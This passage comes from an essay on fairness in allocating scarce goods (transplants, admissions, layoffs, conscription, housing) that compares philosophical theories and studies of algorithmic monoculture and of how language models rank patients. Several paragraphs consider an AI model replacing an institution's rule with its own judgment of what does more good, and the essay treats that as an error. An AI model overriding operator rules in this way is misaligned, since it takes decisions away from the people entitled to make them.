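The kidney studies show more clearly which defaults are stable. The older models reliably gave the same answers when asked again, but some changed their priorities when Dickerson and colleagues removed the earlier questions from the conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had put light drinking above youth, but put youth first after the change. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when comparing a young heavy drinker with an older light drinker, picked whichever one the prompt called Patient A. Repeating a question is therefore a weak test of whether a default is stable, although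 the two small models that ranked households in St. Louis failed that test too.

The newer models' preference for a random choice was more stable. A random choice remained their most common answer after Hosseini and colleagues renamed the option and separated the questions. They also preferred it for two other treatments, a costly lung cancer drug and a hip replacement. On average, the models chose the non-smoker in 16% of kidney cases, 12% of lung cases and 23% of hip cases, and these differences were not statistically significant.

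A few models did change their choices sharply when the treatment changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always randomised in the kidney and lung cases, but chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip cases. Smoking does not cause the hip disease in these cases, but it raises the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery. The model may have been reacting to this worse expected outcome, which would be a sensible reason to treat the hip case differently. However, all three treatments are medical, and a model that keeps the same default across them might still change it when deciding which employees to make redundant.

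### What OpenAI wants its models to follow

The documents developers publish about how their models should behave bear on whether an institution can replace a default with its own rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain includes the Model Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the order as platform (OpenAI), developer, user, guideline and then untrusted text.

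Under that order, a hospital's points table should normally outrank a guideline about how to treat people, unless the table conflicts with OpenAI's higher-level rules. The same revision changed the wording on fairness and kindness from "encourage" to "upholding", according to thezvi. A commitment to uphold fairness doesn't settle whether a kidney should go to the sickest patient or the one who has waited longest, so it can't replace an allocation principle.

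OpenAI also writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that followed this would not replace a hospital's waiting list with a ranking by years of life gained just because the ranking seemed to do more good. OpenAI's models may not always follow this, as the *Model Spec* acknowledges that production models do not yet fully reflect it.

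The four allocation studies measure what a model does when the operator has given it no principle. None of them gave a model an institution's rule to apply, so they don't test whether models follow such rules. How models allocate without a principle will matter even if they reliably follow rules, since a written rule may not mention a factor such as past drinking.

### Whether disagreeing with the public is a mistake

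Hosseini and colleagues use the choices of ordinary people as their benchmark, as do Dickerson and colleagues. This is a natural benchmark, but institutions often depart from it deliberately. The American scores for livers and lungs do not include past drinking or smoking. Doctors may consider drinking when they decide whom to put on the list, because a relapse could damage the new organ, but that reason does not apply in the cases where patients have equal prospects. A model that does not count B's past against B is therefore closer to the official formulas than most people are. Hosseini and colleagues say that they describe the gap without endorsing either side, since there is no consensus that behaviour should count.

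In other cases, people are closer than the models to the official rule. Dickerson and colleagues included pairs of patients with a longer list of characteristics, chosen because they divide opinion. People gave more weight than the models did to time on the waiting list, which is among the most important factors in American kidney allocation. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours a week the patient could work afterwards. The official kidney rule includes expected survival but not working hours, and counting those hours resembles the Seattle committee's judgments of social worth.

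Training a model to agree with the public can move it away from the institution's rules. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best, Qwen3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to predicting 77%. The trained models became less likely to choose patients with fewer dependants. This matched people's choices, but the published formulas ignore a patient's family. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

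Public opinion should influence an allocation rule more than it influences the rule's application. The American transplant network, for example, drew on people's choices between hypothetical patients when it set the weights it uses to allocate lungs. Once an institution has adopted a rule in this way, a model that overrides it makes an error even if most people would agree with the result. Where no rule exists, agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of a good answer, because the majority may be relying on a factor that the institution would exclude if it considered the question, such as whether a patient has children.

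If a model's output describes a patient as responsible for an illness, a doctor who consults the model case by case may assume that its recommendation takes this into account. In the cases that Hosseini and colleagues tested, the recommendation usually did not.

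## Do institutions differ in principle, or only in circumstances?

The argument for giving an AI system a different fairness principle in each domain is strongest if the right principle depends on the good being allocated. If the same principle holds in every domain and only the circumstances differ, a single system could apply it everywhere and still arrive at different rules. The table compares the six cases.

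| Case | Good or burden | Main principle | What is predicted | Who decides | Main scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ transplants | Kidneys, livers, lungs | Need and benefit, plus waiting time for kidneys | Survival with and without a transplant | Doctors list patients and a national body ranks them | A race adjustment that cost Black patients waiting time |
| University admissions | Places | Merit, sometimes with a lottery | Success on the course, at some universities | Admissions officers, within the law | Yale's disguised limits on Jewish students |
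| Layoffs | Loss of a job | Length of service, performance or family duties | Usually nothing | Employers, within laws and union contracts | Houston teachers judged by a secret formula |
| Conscription | Military service | Equal chances for those without an exemption | Nothing | Legislators set exemptions and a draw does the rest | The badly mixed draw of 1969 |
| Homelessness services | Housing and help with rent | Need | Vulnerability, or the risk of jail and hospital | Local networks, under federal rules | A questionnaire of doubtful validity |
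| General language models | Whatever the user asks about | None fixed | Whatever the model infers from the prompt | The user, after reading the answer | None comparable so far |

The "main principle" column simplifies a good deal, because principles also vary within a domain. American programmes give livers to the sickest patients, while the British programme gives them to the patients expected to gain the most survival. Since 2000, Dutch medical schools have used weighted lotteries, selection and lotteries with equal odds. A German employer making layoffs may have to keep a father of three who would lose his job under an American seniority clause.

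Nearly all of these rules also combine several principles, and the same principles recur across domains. Time counts in both kidney allocation, as time spent waiting, and layoffs, as seniority. Having dependants counted towards draft deferments and still counts in German dismissals. Lotteries allocate medical school places in Groningen and select conscripts. It is therefore wrong to describe each domain as following a single principle. The domains may still draw on the same considerations and weigh them differently because of what each good is.

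Much of the contrast between liver and kidney allocation is circumstantial. If a machine could keep liver patients alive as dialysis does kidney patients, liver programmes could probably let them queue as well. Circumstances do not explain the contrast between the American and British rules for allocating livers, which rank patients differently even though doctors in both countries treat the same disease with the same operation. That looks like a difference in principle, but between countries rather than domains.

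### Walzer on what goods mean

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) makes the best-known case that different goods call for different principles of distribution. Walzer argued that people cannot share out a good until they understand what it means to them, and that this meaning determines how they should share it. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, contrasts this view with that of John Rawls, who thought two principles of justice were enough to regulate all the main social goods. Walzer replied that goods as varied as membership, free time, education and political power don't reduce to a short list that two principles could govern. His only universal rule is that people should distribute each good by the criteria of its own sphere.

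Walzer thought that in the modern United States, medical care should be distributed by need, higher education by talent, and punishment and honours by desert. Other societies have understood their goods differently. The ancient Greeks paid for public drama but provided only minimally for the poor, and medieval Europe publicly provided religious care but not medical care.

Several disputes over rationing fit this account. Critics of the Seattle dialysis committee thought income and occupation should not affect decisions about medical treatment, although both are relevant to a bank loan. The dispute over England's 2020 exam grades fits even better. Pupils understood a grade as a record of their own work, so a more accurate forecast of their grades would not have answered their complaint.

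*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) applies Walzer's idea to algorithms. If different spheres follow different logics, a fairness metric that suits one context may not suit another. Equality of opportunity may be the right test for a model used in economic life, but a decision to ban somebody from an online discussion may have more to do with that person's welfare or capabilities, so it would need a different test.

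### Dworkin's objection and Walzer's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reviewed *Spheres of Justice* in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. His main objection was that Americans do not share the meanings Walzer's argument depends on. Walzer had taken public programmes such as Medicare, for the old, and Medicaid, for the poor, as evidence that Americans assign medicine to the sphere of need. Dworkin pointed out that the middle classes still bought far better care than the poor received, which was just as much a part of American practice. Even people who want some care for everyone disagree about whether it should include elective surgery or heart transplants.

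Dworkin suspected that Walzer got from "some public medical care" to "equal care for all" by tacitly assuming a fixed list of spheres, each of which a society must accept whole or not at all. Without that assumption, a society could give everyone basic care and let the rich buy more. Dworkin also objected to the theory's relativism, under which a caste system is just wherever tradition accepts it. He wrote that "justice is our critic not our mirror", which is why people argue about whether their traditions are fair.

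In his reply in The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer denied that spheres are fixed in advance. He wrote that people have to discover them by studying a society's history and institutions, that some goods may have complex principles, and that boundaries can move. His argument about medicine was specific to the United States, which had already decided to pay for care out of common funds for some of its members but not all.

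Walzer also distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People from radically different cultures may share no understanding of a good, in which case they have to negotiate. People within one culture can share an understanding but interpret it differently, as judges do with a constitution. Walzer put affirmative action in the second group, because both sides accept that offices have something to do with talent and performance. He borrowed his model of interpretation from Dworkin, who had imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, looking for the principles that underlie past decisions.

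Dworkin answered that this model worked against Walzer. The American record on medicine fits at least three principles: distribution by the market with some mistaken exceptions, distribution by need with some lapses, or a deliberate compromise between the two. When several principles fit the record, Hercules picks the one closest to abstract justice. Walzer could not accept that method without conceding that justice is more than convention, and he had offered no other way to choose.

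American admissions offer some support for each side. Yale officials who wanted fewer Jewish students disguised their aim by talking in public about high standards, which would have been pointless if the public had not expected universities to select on merit. But that shared understanding does not settle whether a Texan medical school should prefer the applicants with the best grades or the future doctors its state most needs, and the school has to choose a rule. Shared understandings are even less help in writing a formula, because the American transplant network could not work out from the meaning of a lung how many points to give urgency.

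### One principle for every claim

The rival view is that fairness has a single structure and that rules differ because the facts differ. John Broome's theory is a good candidate for that structure. Under it, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, for anything people can have a claim to. The theory also supports the argument for adding lotteries to machine scores.

According to Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, critics often miss that claims create two separate requirements. Claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally. Only the second requirement concerns fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, throwing it away would be perfectly fair to them but a terrible waste. A lottery is second best, since the patients get equal chances but unequal results. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, similarly describes an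 equal chance as a surrogate for an equal claim.

Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should still save the five because the greater good overrides fairness.

Conscription fits Broome's theory best. Healthy 20-year-olds have roughly equal claims to be spared, and armies draw lots among them. In the German dispute over *Wehrgerechtigkeit* (fairness in conscription), the theory supports the claim by lawyers working for Greenpeace that equal chances are less fair than equal service. On this view, Udo Di Fabio's point that the army cannot absorb a whole year group is a reason to accept the less fair lottery.

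The old Dutch medical school lottery also fits Broome's rule, provided that good grades strengthen a claim to a place. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, explains that when people have unequal claims to one indivisible good, the rule is to hold a weighted lottery, which is what the Dutch did. The public outrage when an outstanding pupil lost three times fits less well, because many people evidently thought that such a pupil had earned the place itself and not just better odds.

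Points systems most clearly fail to follow Broome's rule. In the German layoff example, Karin had 68 points and Emre 69, so Karin was certain to lose her job. If the points measured the strength of their claims, Broome's rule would give Karin a 49.6% chance of staying and Emre 50.4%. The employer has little to gain from keeping one rather than the other, so no large benefit outweighs fairness here.

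Broome can reply that the German rule is unfair, since his theory concerns what institutions ought to do. But his theory would be hard to apply, because a weighted lottery requires the ratios between people's claims, while a ranking requires only their order. Take two liver patients with MELD scores of 22 and 12. If the scores were used as weights, the healthier patient would have a 35% chance of getting the next liver. Shifting the scale's zero point so that the scores became 12 and 2 would leave the ranking unchanged but lower that patient's chance to 14%. Critics have argued that nobody could calculate the right weights, although Sharadin defends the theory against such objections.

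The theory also does not fully specify where claims come from. Broome mentions sources such as needs, rights and debts of gratitude, and otherwise relies on readers' ordinary understanding. Need alone does not always create a claim. In Piller's example, a cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

People can also disagree about what someone has a claim to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to a transplant than the old, but if they have a claim to medical treatment, age makes no difference. The dispute over whether the British liver score neglects the young is similar. Broome's principle of proportion cannot resolve such disagreements because it gives institutions a common way to treat claims but does not determine what gives rise to them. Walzer could accept the principle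 and add that the source of a claim depends on the meaning of the good, so Broome's theory still leaves room for a version of plurality.

### Elster's truncated utilitarianism

Elster's candidate for a common principle is more specific about what matters. He thought it was widely held by lawyers, economists and politicians, who have to solve practical problems of allocation, and complained that philosophers had almost entirely ignored it. He called it truncated utilitarianism. In the version that Pies and Viebranz quote, it has four steps:

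1. Maximise total welfare.
2. Depart from that goal if necessary to bring everyone up to a minimum level.
3. Do not guarantee the minimum to people who fall below it because of their own choices.
4. Guarantee it to them after all if severe poverty and deprivation explain why they failed to plan ahead or respond to incentives.

The three candidates from the earlier example can be placed on a welfare scale from 0 to 10. The good would raise A from 1 to 3, B from 4 to 9 and C from 8 to 10.

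| Situation | Who gets the good | Step that decides |
|---|---|---|
| There is no minimum | B, who gains most | 1 |
| The minimum is 3 | A, the only one below it | 2 |
| The minimum is 3, and A's own choices explain A's position | B | 3 |
| As above, but severe poverty explains A's choices | A | 4 |

The principle can therefore produce either a greatest-gain rule or a need rule, depending on the facts and the minimum. Guaranteeing A the minimum lowers total welfare by three points. If the minimum were 5, the good could not bring A up to it, and the four steps do not determine whether A should still come first.

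Lung allocation fits the first two steps fairly well, although in the American score priority rises gradually with urgency, with no fixed minimum. The British liver score follows the first step, at least in its stated aim.

Homelessness services fit this account only in part. A minimum level of welfare could well include a home, which would explain why these services put vulnerable people first. But in the earlier example with three households, transitional housing would halve Malik's risk of returning to homelessness and barely reduce Lopez's. If the aim is to bring people up to a minimum, Malik is the better choice. A neediest-first rule gives the place to Lopez, so it must rest on something else, such as a duty not to abandon the worst-off.

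The third step is closer to public opinion than to the official rules. Most people who judged Hosseini and colleagues' kidney cases held past behaviour against a patient, but the American liver and lung formulas do not penalise it. The language models were more lenient towards patients who could not have known the risks. This resembles the fourth step, although Elster excuses people because of poverty, not ignorance.

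Allocating by merit may increase total welfare if it gives people an incentive to study. But incentives do not explain why English pupils in 2020 still thought they deserved grades for their own work after their exams were cancelled, since a cancelled exam cannot motivate past study. Seniority in layoffs is harder to explain by total welfare, because it can increase the number of people who lose their jobs and protects even long-serving workers who could easily find other work.

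Truncated utilitarianism does worst at explaining conscription. Its first step explains the old student deferments, which were meant to keep useful skills at home, but not the lottery that replaced them. Suppose drafting either of two men would reduce total welfare by the same amount. Tossing a coin between them then has the same expected effect on welfare as simply picking one, so a rule that maximises total welfare gives no reason to toss the coin. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to utilitarian theory in 1967. Most people think the coin toss is fairer, and Broome's theory explains why.

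Elster offered these four steps as a view of justice in society as a whole, so it is not very surprising that they miss some local rules. Neither his theory nor Broome's covers all the cases. Broome's accounts for lotteries but not for the certainty with which points systems decide close cases, while Elster's accounts for much of medicine but not for lotteries. An institution that combined the two would still have to decide how much benefit it takes to outweigh a given amount of unfairness.

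### How context changes ordinary judgments

Surveys might show whether people apply the same idea of fairness in different cases. In the 1980s, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a shop that cut an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour after market wages fell. If the employee had worked there for six months, 83% called the cut unfair, but only 27% objected if the employee left and the shop offered a replacement $7. The job and the wages were the same in both cases, so people's judgments depended on what the worker already had.

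That is strong evidence that context matters, but other surveys suggest that it matters in similar ways in different places. About 82% of Canadians thought it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, as did 83% of respondents in a later survey in Germany and Switzerland. In 1990, 66% of Russians and 68% of Americans objected to a higher price for flowers on a holiday, even though their economies were very different.

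People also trade principles against each other. Wulf Gaertner and colleagues asked students in several countries whether to spend money on basic training for a disabled person or on advanced education for a gifted child. Most chose the disabled person at first. When the researchers increased the benefit of the alternative in this question and a similar one, 26% to 79% of those who had put need first changed their minds, depending on the question and the country. In another study, Indian students were more willing than American students to give a bonus to a needy worker rather than a deserving one, perhaps because they saw more severe poverty around them.

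One interpretation is that people everywhere recognise need, total benefit and reward for what a person has chosen to do, and that context determines how much each one counts. Fairness would then depend on context without each context having its own principle. Walzer, a pluralist, gives this interpretation some support, since his main principles are need, desert and free exchange.

Common principles with adjustable weights can fit almost any result. If people chose need for livers and merit for university places, a believer in common principles would explain the difference by weights and Walzer by separate spheres. To tell these views apart, a researcher would have to fix the weights using one domain's facts and then predict judgments in another. These surveys were not designed for that, and most of them concern prices, pay and income, which are goods that people can buy or divide.

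The wording of a question also affects the answer. Lisa Ordóñez and Barbara Mellers had students compare imaginary societies with different pay. The students mostly called societies fairer when pay tracked work, but mostly wanted to live in those with a higher minimum salary. An institution that asks the public what is "fair" may therefore learn less than it expects about which rule people want.

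### From practice to norm

Some rules differ because different people were able to influence them, not because principles or circumstances differ. Elster divides the people involved into three groups. Legislators and others who set the rules mostly care about efficiency across society. The doctors, admissions officers and draft boards who apply the rules want discretion and good results in their own field. Applicants want the scarce good for themselves, and sometimes organise, as workers do in unions and patients in associations.

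These groups bargain, often over several issues at once. Elster, quoted by Pies and Viebranz, describes groups in immigration politics that trade support for each other's favoured immigrants, or ask for support on an unrelated law in return. The resulting rule may not match anybody's view of what is fair. Bargaining power matters in teacher layoffs too. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's teachers did the same kind of work as teachers elsewhere, but the district could depart from seniority because its state bans collective bargaining.

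A rule can also serve a concealed purpose. In the 1920s the United States used regional quotas, head taxes and a ban on illiterate immigrants largely to keep out people from southern and eastern Europe. Elster groups these rules with Yale's search for geographic diversity. Such rules are badly misleading as evidence of what the allocated good means.

Scandals correct some of these faults, but only the ones people notice. The race adjustment to kidney tests lasted from 1999 until 2022, in part because nobody could see from a single patient's result how much waiting time a whole group was losing. Pies and Viebranz argue that scandals keep happening because each institution suffers only part of the damage it causes, and so does too little to prevent them. When one hospital or university causes a scandal, the public loses trust in all of them, and legislators restrict everyone's discretion.

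Elster was cautious about drawing norms from practice. He had hoped that his studies would clarify basic questions of justice, but later wrote that this hope was "largely frustrated". He thought findings about people's views of justice could play a "useful, if modest" role by helping theorists choose which institutions to examine most closely.

He goes further in his case for truncated utilitarianism, which he recommends partly because experienced decision-makers believe in it. They have repeatedly faced hard choices, he argues, while philosophers mostly consult their intuitions about imaginary ones. Pies and Viebranz object that this misreads Rawls, whose method starts from considered judgments rather than raw intuitions.

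Experience teaches officials things that theorists overlook. Draft boards learned that men would marry to avoid service, and transplant authorities learned that doctors would put foetuses on waiting lists. Such experience teaches officials how a rule works, but it does not make them authorities on how many years of a young patient's life should outweigh an older patient's greater urgency.

Another reason for an AI system to follow an institution's rule is that the institution may have the right to set it. A parliament can decide how to share out military service even if another method would be somewhat fairer, and software that substituted the other method without disclosure would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it. This reason holds even if Walzer is wrong about social meanings. It is weaker when the rule's makers had to hide its purpose, as Yale did, because applicants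 and the public then had no chance to contest it.

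## What happens when every domain keeps its own rule

A society can use many allocation principles without being inconsistent. A hospital can give livers to the sickest patients while a university gives places to the applicants with the best grades. Two rules conflict only if they require different allocations of the same good, and these rules cover different goods.

Three problems remain. Separate institutions may keep refusing the same people. Decisions that are each fair may add up to an unfair result. And some cases belong to two domains, so whoever chooses which domain's rule applies also decides who benefits.

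### Refusals that fall on the same people

From childhood to old age, a person seeks scarce goods from many institutions, any of which can refuse. Elster, quoted by Pies and Viebranz, says that the total effect may be "grossly unfair" but that "there is no mechanism of redress". He compares this to how people who each act rationally can all end up worse off. Someone refused by many institutions suffers cumulative disadvantage, even if each one followed its own rule correctly. Das warns that the losses may also be concentrated in one group.

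Walzer's theory suggests that separate rules can have the opposite effect. His ideal is complex equality, in which a person's position in one sphere gives no advantage in any other. In an example that Knoll quotes, voters choose one citizen over another for political office. The two are then unequal in politics but not in general, as long as the winner does not also get better medical care or schools for their children. The main threat to complex equality is what Walzer calls a dominant good, such as money, which lets its owners command many other goods just because they have it. If no good is dominant, people who lose in one sphere may win in another, and nobody wins in every sphere.

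Losses can offset each other in this way only if they don't all fall on the same people. Suppose five institutions each refuse half the population.

| How the five decisions are related | Share of people refused all five times |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3% |
| Half the people have a 70% risk each time, the others 30% | 9% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% |
| Four perfectly correlated, the fifth favours people the other four refused | 0% |

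In every row, the average person loses 2.5 times out of five. Even the moderate difference in risk in the second row nearly triples the share of people who lose all five times.

The last row shows how using different principles can protect people. Homelessness services that put the most vulnerable first offer similar protection to people who have lost out at school and at work. If all five institutions ranked people by one score instead, the lower half would get nothing. Cumulative disadvantage is therefore a stronger objection to institutions relying on the same facts about people, or the same software, than to their using separate principles.

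### Whether shared software makes refusals coincide

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. A common fear is that they will all refuse the same people, as in the argument for adding lotteries to machine scores.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this effect outcome homogenisation. They propose measuring it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

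They then tested whether shared training data raises the ratio. In one experiment, they used American census records to train separate models to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. The three models were trained either on the same sample of people or on separate samples. Across the datasets they tried, sharing a sample generally produced more homogenisation, although error rates were nearly identical, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. A group fairness metric could miss it too, because the effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

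Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch were more likely to fail the same people than models built on a shared one. The researchers suggest that the shared model's much broader training data may have kept it from learning the quirks of a small dataset.

Commercial systems also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets, covering speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. When one system improved, cases that both of the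 others got wrong made up 27% of those it could have improved on, but only about 10% of its gains.

Some cases are harder than others, so even systems with nothing in common would make some of the same errors. People's errors overlap too. In Toups and colleagues' study of skin lesion diagnoses, two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than two models' did. However, the models' overlap was worst for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly with skin colour.

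These studies count errors, but a refusal isn't always an error. The best data on refusals come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through the software company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The company kept the results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

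The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Positions differ in how selective they are, but the rates were still above chance after the researchers adjusted for this.

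They contrast this with an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. There, the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that the excess may be distinctive to relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists deliberately made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who share no software would still agree about some of them.

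Employers that use different language models may still reject the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors overlap substantially, and more so among the more accurate models. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten fairly small models from different developers to choose between pairs of invented job applicants. If the models had chosen at random, at least nine of the ten would have rejected the same applicant about 1% of the time. The actual figure was 5.6% before developers trained the models to follow instructions and 17.3% afterward.

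Most of that increase seems justified, because the finished models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more about who was suitable. But they also shared a bias against older applicants. At least nine of them turned down 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will end up jobless whether or not employers share one. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, because the first firm has hired its favourite and the runner-up may now be at the top of the list. Different algorithms can also exclude people in odd ways, since someone whom every firm ranks second can go without a job if each firm has a different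 favourite.

This is a good reply about hiring when the number of jobs is fixed, but not about a person's whole life. One job is usually enough, so what matters within the labour market is how many people get none. But a university place cannot replace a kidney or a home. Even if the number of refusals in each domain is fixed, as in the table above, the number of people refused in every domain can vary.

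None of this research follows the same people through hiring, housing and medicine. The census experiment comes closest, but it measured mistakes in predicting people's circumstances rather than actual refusals. We therefore still do not know how far shared software links refusals across domains.

### Combining decisions that are fair separately

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that a system can be unfair even if each part is fair by itself. Suppose two groups of pupils apply to colleges that all use the same rule. In group 1, half the pupils are strong and certain to get in, and the other half are weak and have a 50% chance. Everyone in group 2 is average and has a 75% chance. Each college therefore admits 75% of each group. Dwork and Ilvento calculated what happens when pupils need one success in two attempts. The last row adds the case where they need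 both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | 75% | 75% |
| At least one success in two | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Two successes in two | 62.5% | 56.25% |

Group 2 does better if pupils need only one offer, and group 1 does better if they need two approvals. Both decisions used the same rule and passed the same test, so making every institution use the same measure would not have prevented the gap.

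The gap is not necessarily unfair. When one offer is enough, a second attempt brings pupils' chances closer together, raising weak pupils from 50% to 75% and average pupils from 75% to about 94%. Dwork and Ilvento treat the failed group test as a technicality in this case, since the colleges could pass it only by ignoring real differences between pupils. Requiring two approvals is more troubling because it widens the gap between average and weak pupils from 25 percentage points to 31.

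Students often need approvals from two domains, admission and financial aid, because an offer is of little use to a poor student without aid. A college may judge admission by ability and aid by need, but neither standard determines which students should have a similar chance of attending. Yale's refusal of aid to poor applicants in the 1920s worked because they needed both admission and aid to attend.

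Domains can also interfere with each other by competing for the same people. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a website with room for one advertisement. Suppose a seller of household goods bids to reach 60% of women and 20% of men, because women are more likely to buy. An employer bids to reach half of the qualified people of each sex, but the seller pays more and wins whenever both bid. The job advertisement then reaches 20% of qualified women (half of the 40% the seller leaves) and 40% of qualified men, even though the employer bid for both sexes at the same rate and the seller had an ordinary commercial reason to favor women.

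The employer could bid more for women until the two rates match. But if the seller values new mothers most and keeps outbidding the employer for them, the extra advertisements will go to other women. The rates would then match, but new mothers still would not hear about the jobs. The employer might be unable to detect this, because it may not be allowed to ask who has children.

Dwork and Ilvento propose that the website first pick an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then apply that advertiser's rule. With even odds, the job advertisement would reach 25% of qualified women and 25% of qualified men. But the advertising space would be empty more often. In the example, the share of qualified women who see any advertisement falls from 80% to 55%. A website can tolerate this, but a transplant programme could not accept a method that leaves usable organs without a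 recipient.

An audit of pooled results can also miss unfairness in individual positions. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But considered separately, about one in ten positions fell short of the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Regulators therefore need to test both the pooled results and each position, whichever fairness measure they use.

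### Who decides which domain a case belongs to

Medical school places belong to both education and health care. Pupils expect good grades to count, while patients need doctors who will stay in the region. In such cases the two domains' rules conflict over the same good, so the argument that different goods can have different rules does not defend letting each domain keep its own.

Software makes these cases more common because an institution can easily reuse a score from another domain. Lenders use credit scores to predict whether people will repay debts. In most American states, car insurers also set prices partly by scores based on credit records. Employers can check a version of an applicant's credit report with permission, though it usually does not include the score.

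Suppose Dina and Omar apply for the same cashier job. Dina has six years of experience but missed several loan payments after a stay in hospital. Omar has one year of experience and a clean credit record. If the employer treats this as an ordinary hiring decision, it chooses Dina for her experience. If it treats the job as a position of financial trust, it may use a lender's standard and choose Omar. Both standards make sense in their own domains, and who gets the job depends on which one the employer applies.

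Walzer's rule, which Knoll quotes, is that nobody should receive one good merely because they possess another, "without regard to the meaning" of the good received. A good credit record that also brings cheaper insurance and better jobs looks like a dominant good. But insurers can appeal to the word "merely". In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, found that credit-based scores did predict the cost of car insurance claims, so an insurer can say that it is pricing risk, as insurers normally do. The same study found that Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among those with the lowest scores.

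Walzer's rule counts more clearly against using credit records in hiring than in insurance, because employers have a weaker defence. In 2010 a representative of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. The rule does not settle the insurance case, because some people regard car insurance as a condition of getting to work and think that only a person's driving should affect the price. They disagree with insurers about what the good means, and Dworkin objected that Walzer's theory cannot resolve such disagreements.

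Reusing credit records also adds to cumulative disadvantage. Someone who loses a job may fall behind on a loan, then pay more for car insurance and have more trouble finding work. The lender, the insurer and the employer may each have a different rule, but all three penalize the person for the same spell of bad luck.

Several American states restrict employers' use of credit reports but make exceptions for certain jobs, such as those that involve handling large sums. Legislators decide in public, before anyone applies, which jobs count as positions of financial trust. Some jobs will still be borderline, but employers and software companies have less room to pick whichever domain gives the result they want. A general language model doesn't provide this protection, because it has to infer the domain from the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change its answer.

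### What tax and welfare can repair

Elster's claim that nothing makes up for the total of a person's refusals seems too strong, because modern states tax high incomes and support people on low ones. Someone whom universities and employers keep refusing will probably earn little, so they will pay less tax and may qualify for benefits, whoever refused them and for whatever reason. Institutions could then keep their own rules while the state guaranteed everyone a minimum, as Elster's own truncated utilitarianism recommends.

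This works fairly well when the loss is mainly one of income. It cannot help a patient who dies while waiting for a liver, and it is a poor substitute for a missed education. Income is also a crude measure of how often institutions have refused someone. If two people each earn $20,000, one because she prefers to work part-time and the other because 40 employers turned her down, an income tax treats them the same. Some of the help is also scarce. American homelessness services have to ration housing, so a person seeking redress may face another institution with its own rule and faulty score.

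Walzer would rather stop losses from spreading by blocking the exchange of one good for another. Knoll points out that Walzer was inconsistent about who should do this. He expected ordinary people to defend the boundaries of their own spheres without large-scale state action, but elsewhere gave the task to political power. Shared software makes it harder to rely on ordinary people, because an admissions officer cannot know that a landlord uses the same data. Toups and colleagues similarly argue that decision-makers often cannot see each other's decisions and have no incentive to fix the overall result alone.

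A regulator could check whether the same people keep losing, but only by linking their records from schools, employers, hospitals and housing services. Bommasani and colleagues' measure of homogenisation for individuals requires this kind of data. Institutions with access to the linked records could start treating a refusal in one domain as a reason for refusal in the next, so the regulator would have to keep the records from those institutions.

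## What happens when one fairness measure is used everywhere

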